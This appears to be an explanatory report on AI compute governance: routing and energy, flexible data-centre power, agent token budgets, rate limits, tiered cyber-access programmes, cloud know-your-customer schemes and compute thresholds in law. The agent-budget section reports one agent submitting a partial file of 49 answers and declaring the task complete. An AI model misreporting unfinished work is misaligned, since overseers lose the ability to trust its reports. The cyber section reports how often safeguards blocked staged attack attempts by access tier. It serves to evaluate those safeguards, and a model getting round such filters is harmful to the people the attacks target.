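Researchers have measured quality in many studies of routing, which means choosing a model for each query. Some routers predict from the query alone which model it needs. Others use a cascade, in which a small model answers every query and the router passes those with doubtful answers to a larger model.

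The saving from a cascade depends on how often it escalates. If the small model uses energy *s* per query, the large one uses *L*, and the router escalates a share *r* of queries, the average energy per query is *s* + *rL*. Compared with always using the large model, the saving is:

1 − *r* − *s*/*L*

If the small model uses a fifth as much energy as the large one, escalating a quarter of queries saves 55%, escalating half saves 30%, and escalating 80% saves nothing.

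In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a router on three pairs of models, each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a large one of 3 to 4 billion. The router escalated the queries on which the small model was least confident. Escalating a quarter of queries used 26% to 63% less energy than sending them all to the large model. Escalating half saved between nothing and 37%, partly because the router can pick out the longest inputs, which take the most energy to process.

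These savings reduced accuracy. On a reading test, one small model answered 49% of questions correctly and its larger partner 74%. Escalating half the questions to the larger model gave 66%, which was better than the 62% from escalating a random half but eight points worse than using the large model throughout. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the small models' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. They got between 63% and 86% wrong even among the fifth of questions on which they were most confident.

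The router also escalated questions at different rates depending on their language. In one case, the highest and lowest rates among four languages differed by 30 percentage points. An international company could therefore unintentionally give some offices a worse model. Hossen and colleagues removed the gap by giving each language the same quota of escalations, with little loss of overall accuracy.

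Those were very small models answering multiple-choice questions. The best evidence for stronger models comes from *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared routers on a pool of 13 leading models and ten difficult sets of tasks. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the most accurate model in the pool, at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers could not match GPT-5 at any setting. The commercial router OpenRouter did worst, with results 24.7% below GPT-5's, although it chose from its own list of models.

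Much of what good routers learn seems fairly crude, such as how to tell mathematics from programming. They often fail to pick the one model that could have answered an unusual query. In a separate test by Li and colleagues with 20 small models, two of the leading routers correctly answered only about 24% of the queries that at most three of the models got right.

Earlier studies reported much larger savings. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites a cascade called FrugalGPT that matched GPT-4's accuracy on a task about news headlines at a fifth of the cost. A router called Hybrid LLM sent 40% of queries to the smaller of two models, with no measured loss of quality when the models were similar and a 2.9% loss with a different pair. But Li and colleagues had difficulty saving money without losing accuracy when they ran both methods on their harder tasks.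 The share of easy queries probably explains much of the difference, since a cheap model could handle most of the headlines.

An office that mostly wants summaries could therefore save 65% with no loss of quality, but that is about twice the saving the best router achieved on difficult work. An organisation can estimate how much it could save by running a sample of its own requests through both the small and the large model and grading the answers.

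The routing studies also suggest that a governor meant to manage energy use shouldn't sort by model size alone. In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same school-level problem about guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. A model with half a billion parameters solved it using 82 joules. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, used 638 joules and got it wrong. A version of DeepSeek-R1 the same size as Llama got it right but used 2,864 joules. Davis's governor would put both of the larger models in FULL, although one used more than four times as much energy as the other.

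The alternative is to measure how much energy each model actually uses. Siddiqui and colleagues ran every question in their training set through all nine models in their pool, recorded the energy used and whether the answer was correct, and trained a small model to choose among the nine. This router used 23% less energy per answer than a rival, UniRoute, at similar accuracy (1,692 joules against 2,192). Low-energy models were enough to reach about 60% accuracy, but higher accuracy required using high-energy models much more often. *GreenServ* (2026) describes a router that needs no trial beforehand because it learns from results as it runs. It used 31% less energy than routers with fixed rules and was 22% more accurate.

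### Slowing work down instead of refusing it

Davis's governor has no queue. When the power runs out, it refuses requests, even if solar power will return in an hour. Much AI work can wait that long, particularly training and processing large batches of documents, so an operator can often cut its power use by delaying or slowing jobs.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested this at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Most of them work for Emerald AI, the company that makes the control software. They sorted jobs into tiers according to how much average speed each could lose over three to six hours:

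| Tier | Permitted slowdown |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% |

On 1 and 3 May 2025, during peak local demand, the team had to cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. The software met the target both times, and every job stayed within its permitted slowdown.

To save power, the software could cap the power of each chip, which slows many jobs only slightly. It could also save a job's progress and pause it, or continue the job on fewer chips. The team tried different ways of sharing the slowdown among jobs. A "greedy" policy slowed the most flexible jobs first and so disturbed the fewest people, while a "fair" policy spread the slowdown over all the jobs that could take it.

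The make-up of the cluster limits how much power it can give up. In one of the four mixes of jobs that the team used, 14 of the 32 machines ran Flex 3 jobs, four ran Flex 2 and 14 ran Flex 0. If power fell exactly in line with speed, slowing every job to its limit would save:

14/32 × 50% + 4/32 × 25% = 25%

That would leave no margin. Power caps help because they can reduce a chip's power by more than they reduce its speed. But a cluster that mostly runs real-time inference could cut little of its power use, and the software in the trial did not adjust that kind of work.

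Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total and broke none of the speed guarantees. The conditions were favourable, however, because they chose the jobs themselves and measured beforehand how each responded to less power. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes a later, more demanding trial in London, where the software controlled 96 newer chips for five days in December 2025 without knowing which jobs would start or when. The grid operator and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, sent 22 requests to cut power, some without warning.

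In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) describe software that cuts a cluster's power use on request. The software took its tiers from the priorities that the cluster's scheduler already used, so the operator didn't need to label every job again. One request simulated the sudden loss of two power stations after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by 30% in under 40 seconds. Other requests were for reductions of 10% to 40% lasting between two and ten hours. During a long reduction, the most important jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance, while less important ones slowed down or waited until off-peak hours.

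Operators can send live queries to another location, since they can't delay them until the evening. Williams and colleagues moved 10% of a Virginia cluster's inference traffic to Illinois during a winter peak in electricity demand. *XWind* (2026) takes the idea further, with small data centres at wind farms and a router that distributes queries among them.

An operator with its own battery also can't judge each request only by the power available at that moment, because running a large job at noon may leave no charge for urgent requests at night. *Carbon-Aware Compute–Power Scheduling for AI Data Centers with Microgrid Prosumer Operations* therefore treats job placement, cooling, electricity purchases and storage as one problem over time. Davis's sample request includes a solar forecast, which would be a first step towards this kind of planning.

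These schemes depend on users labelling their jobs honestly. If Flex 0 costs no more than Flex 3, everyone has a reason to call their job urgent. Colangelo and colleagues suggest offering lower prices or better access to chips to users who accept a slowdown. In an organisation where individual users don't pay for compute, managers may have to assign the tiers.

### Token budgets for agents

Agent tasks are harder to budget for than single questions. An agent may search files, run code and correct its own mistakes. Its cost can grow faster than the number of steps it takes. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record of the task, and the model rereads the whole record at every step. After 50 steps, it will have read 2.55 million tokens. After 100, it will have read 10.1 million, almost four times as many. Providers often charge less for text the model has read before, which reduces the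 growth in cost.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends two kinds of limit. A budget for each task or user controls total spending, while a limit on tokens per minute, shared by all the agents on an account, protects the service from overload. Neither can replace the other, because an agent stuck in a loop could stay under a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute and still use 144 million in a day. Fifty agents could also each be well within their task budgets and still overload the server if they all started at once. To handle such a surge, the handbook advises putting people's live requests ahead of batch work and rejecting new tasks when the queue is full.

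Agents without such limits have caused expensive accidents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, across 21 software frameworks. In a typical failure, an agent keeps retrying a step that costs a few cents, and the bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from public reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they show that the problem recurs in many systems but not how common it is.

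In eleven cases in the catalogue, an agent's helpers overspent together because each checked the same balance without reserving money first. Khan reproduced this fault, and the agents exceeded their budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when the program locked the balance so that only one helper at a time could check it and reserve money. Khan also wrote a budget tool in the programming language Rust that prevents code with this fault from compiling. For a single agent, four lines of ordinary Python worked just as well.

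Reserving the right amount is harder than keeping the balance accurate. A cautious estimate based on text length set aside four to six times the actual cost of calls. An estimate that adjusted to past calls reduced this to about twice the cost. Exact token counts almost eliminated the excess, but took between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds per call. Reasoning models remain a problem for all of these methods. Khan warns that some providers' output limits don't cover hidden reasoning, so operators using those providers also have to set a separate control on how long the model reasons.

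Most governors can't stop an agent at the exact token where its budget ends. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for formal limits on agents, notes that a program typically learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends. It distinguishes soft enforcement, where the prompt tells the agent how much budget it has left but the agent may ignore this, from hard enforcement, where separate software halts the agent. Hard enforcement takes effect between steps, so one long call can still exceed the budget. The test system in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for chip design, uses hard enforcement. It checks the budget before each call and after each use of a tool, then stops any agent that is over the limit and grades whatever it has finished.

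Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can waste almost all the compute it has used. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), researchers gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into reusable tools that need little compute. The budget ran out in 21 of 60 runs. When the researchers repeated those runs without the forced stop, some agents did substantially better, so the limit had cut off useful work. A large budget doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep working, though. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

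Better models won't necessarily manage their budgets better. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how well an agent did its tasks and how well it estimated the budget it still needed. They propose that an agent should estimate at every step the least and the most budget it still needs, and alert someone when it is unlikely to finish. That person could then add to the budget or end the task before the budget runs out.

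The trade publication TechTarget lists three things a system can do at the limit: continue in a reduced form, ask a person, or halt tasks that aren't critical. The right choice depends on what state the work would be in if the agent stopped. An agent that is reading documents can usually stop at any point and hand over its notes. An agent halfway through changing a customer database needs enough budget left to finish or undo the change. The governor could reserve, say, the last tenth of the budget for this and block the agent from using it to start new work.

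The basic checks are fast. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, measured a system that validates each step of an agent's work, issues a single-use approval token and writes a log entry. This added 33.3 milliseconds per task, or 1.1% of a three-second model call. For a small model that answers in 0.3 seconds, the same delay would be 11% of the call. Checking the rules took less than 0.05 milliseconds, and much of the remaining time was spent saving records to disk.

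Prifti and colleagues left out the time a language model would need to judge the work, which could easily exceed the time taken by everything else. Khan's exact token counts show how quickly a more careful check can come to take up most of the approval time. One count can take up to 1.7 seconds, which is about 50 times as long as the whole approval process and more than half as long as the three-second call it is meant to control.

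## Access tiers at model and cloud providers

A company that sells AI to the public can't settle priorities with its users the way an employer can, because its customers are strangers and some of them write programs that send thousands of requests a minute. The first control customers meet is usually a rate limit, which caps requests or tokens per unit of time.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, enforces its limits with an algorithm called the token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The bucket holds permits, which programmers confusingly also call tokens. It refills at a steady rate *r* until it reaches its capacity *C*, and each request removes some permits. If a bucket holds *L* permits after one request, then *t* seconds later it holds:

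min(*C*, *L* + *r* × *t*)

Suppose a customer may use 60,000 text tokens a minute, and each text token uses one permit. The bucket holds at most 60,000 permits, starts full and refills at 1,000 permits a second.

| Time | Event | Permits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Three requests of 18,000 tokens arrive together and run | 6,000 |
| 4 s | The bucket has refilled to 10,000, and the server refuses a fourth request of 18,000 | 10,000 |
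| 12 s | The bucket has refilled to 18,000, and the retry runs | 0 |

When the server refuses the fourth request, it can calculate the wait exactly. The bucket is 8,000 permits short, so the customer should try again in eight seconds. An immediate retry would fail and, at OpenAI, also count towards the limit. If the error doesn't include a waiting time, OpenAI recommends lengthening the delay after each failure and adding a small random amount, which keeps programs that failed at the same time from all retrying at once.

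The refill rate sets the long-run average, and the capacity limits the size of bursts. Over *T* seconds, a customer can use at most *C* + *rT*. In the example, that is 120,000 tokens in the first minute, twice the nominal limit. *Claude rate limits*, a guide by the software vendor Morph, puts the capacity of Anthropic's buckets at a full minute's allowance, which would permit such bursts. But Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so customers can't count on being able to burst.

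Providers also differ in which tokens they count toward rate limits. OpenAI may count the declared maximum length of an answer, while Anthropic counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum does not use up the customer's limit. For most models, Anthropic also excludes input that was recently processed and cached. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. This especially helps agents, which reread the same record at every step.

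### Limits on sudden growth

A customer can stay within its rate limit and still strain the servers by going from almost no usage to the maximum in a few seconds. Both companies therefore also limit how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute would take ten such increases, or about two and a half hours.

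Anthropic limits a customer's per-minute use of a model to their highest use in any recent minute plus a fixed step, which varies by model. If the step were 100,000 tokens, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute would take an hour and a half. The limit falls again after a period of low use.

These ramp limits are probably the closest thing in everyday commercial use to a limit on distance from baseline. But the baseline is only the customer's recent usage, which nobody has judged to be safe, and a patient attacker can raise it gradually.

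### What moves a customer up

Rate limits rise with the customer's usage tier. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives a fixed price for each tier, while Anthropic assigns tiers automatically based on past use and "account standing". The token limits below are for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tier | How a customer gets there | Monthly spending limit | Tokens per minute |
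|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Use and account standing | $500 | 2 million in, 400,000 out |
| Anthropic Build | Use and account standing | $1,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out |
| Anthropic Scale | Use and account standing | $200,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out |

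OpenAI also has a free tier, and Anthropic has a lower Evaluation tier for some new customers. Above the Scale tier, Anthropic's customers negotiate their own limits with its staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic used to have similar rules for moving customers to higher tiers. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, reproduces an older list of five paid tiers. The highest required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first payment. OpenAI's current list has no waiting periods. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers had to make a deposit and wait before moving up. Anthropic no longer moves customers up for making a deposit, according to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, but customers who use at least half of their limits can ask for higher ones.

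A minimum account age probably screens out fraud better than a minimum spend. Someone with a stolen credit card can spend $500 in a minute but would have to wait to meet a one-month age requirement. But neither requirement shows what the customer is doing. Usage tiers mostly sort customers by payment record and likely capacity needs. Even when OpenAI lists misuse as a reason for rate limits, its example is an attacker who floods the service with requests.

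The limits are also far too high to stop small harmful jobs. The botnet Puri costed needed 50,000 to 100,000 posts. OpenAI's Build tier allows 5,000 requests a minute, so a customer who had paid $5 could generate all the posts in 10 to 20 minutes, if each prompt and its post totalled no more than 200 tokens. OpenAI's content filters might still catch this.

### Tiers that sort by hazard

A provider has to know more about its customers to sort by hazard. In 2025, OpenAI began reserving some advanced models for developers who had verified their identity with a government document. Verification took a few minutes and required no minimum spending. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name.

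The more elaborate schemes of 2026 concern cybersecurity, where finding and fixing a flaw takes much the same skills as exploiting it. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They used it to look for flaws in important software, in an initiative called Project Glasswing. That month, OpenAI opened its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered those in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It favours objective criteria and automated identity checks instead.

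By autumn, the two approaches looked more alike. Anthropic's generally available models still block most cyber work, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in which approved users face fewer blocks. OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The conditions below come from Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's equivalents, including *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

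| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, multi-factor login |
| Anthropic Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of past security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
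| Anthropic Specialized | Break-in tests of power grids, flight systems and similar | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on |

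More hazardous work gets closer scrutiny. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, and has no target time for Specialized applications. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and supplies a recent test report, contract or client reference.

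OpenAI also sorts access by model and by request. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, requires Red and a further approval. After approval, an administrator must still switch the access on, and for the newest models the user must also turn it on for the request. An approved tester's ordinary work can therefore still run under the standard safeguards, which partly solves the problem of putting harmless and harmful questions from the same account in one tier.

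Both companies try to stop approved customers from passing their access on. OpenAI forbids them from using Daybreak for their own customers or other outsiders, and sends firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets an approved firm do security work for clients after a second application, but the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

At both companies, more hazardous work requires more paperwork and a longer wait, but neither uses price to restrict it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, without some of the safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a listing in a software directory. OpenAI warns that no purchase or contract can guarantee Daybreak access. It also subsidises some users of its most hazardous tools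 through a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes.

### Do the hazard tiers work?

Anthropic has tested whether its safeguards treat the tiers differently. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

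| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 successes amount to 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. The filters therefore seem to do what Anthropic designed them to do. The four successes under Defense are less reassuring, because if every attempt had an independent 8% chance, someone who tried ten times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. Anthropic could notice the failed attempts, since the programme generally requires it to keep customers' data for monitoring.

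This test measures the filters, but the safety of the Red Team tier depends almost entirely on the vetting, because the filters would have stopped none of these 50 attempts by a dishonest applicant who got in. Neither company has published how many dishonest applicants its checks catch, and that would be hard to measure because the number who pass undetected is unknown.

There is more evidence on what approved users have achieved. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown.

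Giving defenders early access helps only if they fix the flaws before attackers get similar tools. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and some patches went uncounted, but it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its data. He also denied that Anthropic's Mythos model was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is some evidence that it is better than Anthropic's earlier models, at least. Mozilla found and fixed 271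 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Some security researchers object that attackers can download an open model and remove its safeguards, while defenders on Daybreak Blue still run into limits, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag behind the restricted ones. If they lag far behind, keeping the better models from attackers is worth some inconvenience to defenders, but otherwise the restrictions mostly slow down people who follow rules. Faster approval would help in either case, but Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand.

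Tiered access can also require customers to give up some privacy. OpenAI reserves the right to limit access for customers who don't let it keep their data, since it can't see what they do. Security teams have some of the best reasons to use these models, but they may also have good reason to refuse monitoring because they handle some of a company's most sensitive information. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage the companies control.

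### Public supercomputers

Public supercomputing centres provide the clearest case of scrutiny that grows with the size of the request. Researchers in the United States can apply for time on national machines through ACCESS, a programme of the National Science Foundation. It awards credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. In 2025, it had four tiers:

| Tier | Credits | What the applicant had to provide |
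|---|---|---|
| Explore | Up to 400,000 | A short description of the project |
| Discover | Up to 1.5 million | A one-page proposal |
| Accelerate | Up to 3 million | A proposal of up to three pages, for review by a panel |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | A proposal of up to ten pages, for a panel that considers applications twice a year |

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, reviews larger requests more thoroughly. Teams that want to test or develop their code can get a modest allocation after a technical check. Applications for its much larger Regular and Extreme Scale allocations also go through scientific peer review.

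The review limits requests in place of a price. Researchers get the computing time for free, so without some hurdle everyone would ask for the maximum. Writing three pages is a small burden for someone who needs 3 million credits but a nuisance for someone who needs a thousand, so most applicants have a reason to choose the tier that fits. The tiers also save reviewers' time, because no panel has to meet to consider a student's first experiment.

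Reviewers mainly judge whether the research is good and whether the code will use the machine efficiently. A well-written proposal for dangerous work could score highly on both and be approved unless reviewers also asked about safety. They are well placed to ask because they read a description of the work before it runs. Commercial providers could review very large jobs this way, but it would be impractical for API calls, which need an answer within seconds.

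### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues would apply more scrutiny to the largest customers of commercial clouds, for reasons of safety. They argue that governments have few ways to check what AI developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing incentives to hide things. Because the chips for a frontier model cost so much that many developers rent them, a small number of cloud companies are in a position to notice most of these projects. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for them:

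- As securers, they would protect models and data from theft and sabotage.
- As record keepers, they would note who used how much compute.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers report about their workloads.
- As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks have similar duties under money-laundering rules. Cloud companies must also report child sexual abuse material.

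The proposal covers companies that rent out hardware at the scale needed for frontier AI. It leaves out services that sell access to a finished model, so it wouldn't apply to most of the API customers in the commercial tiers above. It also covers developers with their own data centres, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules by treating its training runs as internal use.

### Knowing the customer

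Egan and Heim worked out the identity check in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrow the idea from banking, where a know-your-customer check establishes who a client is and who stands behind it. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government and the industry agree on an amount of compute that indicates frontier development, and update it as technology changes.
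2. A cloud company verifies the identity of any customer above that threshold.
3. It keeps records of the customer's use and reports high-risk customers to the government.
4. If necessary, it suspends the customer's access.

Someone renting eight chips for a weekend would notice no difference, while a company asking for 20,000 chips for three months would have to show who owned it. Egan and Heim see this as more precise than export controls on chips, because a cloud company can limit how much compute a foreign customer gets and cut off access later.

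A US executive order, no longer in force, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to domestic customers, since an American company could just as well develop a dangerous model.

Privacy is an obvious objection. Companies rent computers on the understanding that the provider won't look at what they run, and many would hesitate to train a valuable model on a machine whose owner reports to the government. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme can rely mostly on records that cloud providers already keep, and that it would apply to only a few very large customers. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove further details, such as what data they trained on, without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

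This is a fairly good answer for large clusters, because their users are companies and the records show little about any individual. It is much weaker for API calls. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, while monitoring a training run does not. The checks would also have to handle a huge number of small requests, many of them written by software. A determined user could spread their requests over many accounts so that no account stood out. The cybersecurity programmes avoid some of this difficulty by checking only customers who apply for extra access.

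Competition is a harder problem because several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or have close ties to a developer. Microsoft works with OpenAI, for example, and both Amazon and Google work with Anthropic. American and British competition authorities were already looking into such relationships when Heim and colleagues wrote their proposal. They expect it to have little effect on competition, because it covers only the largest cloud companies and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

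That addresses the worry that paperwork would overwhelm small firms, but conflicts of interest remain a concern. Under the scheme, a cloud company could be legally required to investigate a customer that competes with its own AI business, and perhaps to cut that customer off. The company would also be tempted to enforce the rules less strictly against its own AI business. Letting a regulator decide whether to suspend a customer, and having the cloud company only carry out the decision, would reduce both problems, though the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the evidence.

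Even a well-run scheme could push customers to clouds in countries without such checks, and foreign governments might avoid American clouds that report to Washington. Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it. Ansari also cites the concern that capable open models don't need a large cloud, so strict checks on the biggest providers would not affect anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware.

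## Compute thresholds and licences in law

Egan and Heim's identity checks are only a proposal, but the European Union, the US government and three American states now have compute thresholds in law. Most thresholds impose a duty on whoever crosses them. For example, the developer of a very large model must publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to start training. Export law is stricter. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents too much computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. That rule uses total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of chip power.

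| Law | What it measures | Threshold | Who must act | Result of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower level | Training compute | 10^23 FLOP | Model provider | Duty to document the model |
| EU AI Act, upper level | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Model provider | Duty to notify, test, secure and report |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million a year | Developer | Duty to publish and report |
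| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million a year | Developer | Duty to publish and report |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Training compute and revenue | Similar to California's | Large developer | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| US remote-access rule | Chip capacity rented to certain companies | 12 million TPP | Chip supplier or data-centre operator | Licence needed |

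### The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Owners had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Neither group needed permission. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state legislatures have kept its figure of 10^26.

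California's first attempt at a compute threshold, SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All of these developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue.

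The revenue test exempts universities and small firms from the heaviest paperwork. It also exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue, even if its model is as capable as any other.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can show the state whether a company follows its own safety plan, but only after the company has acted.

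### Two levels in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help developers work out whether their model is general-purpose. This threshold is only indicative, and the model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video.

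Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which falls between the two levels. Its provider would have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties.

A provider whose model crosses the upper level must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross it. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

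A model above the upper threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. This partly answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, provided that the Commission identifies such models.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, but developers do not need its permission to train one.

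### Renting what a company may not buy

American export controls set thresholds for individual chips. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a law firm's summary of the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip is controlled if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance relative to its area is high enough. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, well above the first threshold.

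Chinese companies could not buy such chips freely, so many rented them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described these arrangements in May as perfectly legal, even when the data center was in the United States. It found that Chinese customers had signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the capacity from more than $21 billion of investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

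The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, changed this with an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026. Such a rule takes effect at once, while the agency is still collecting comments. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

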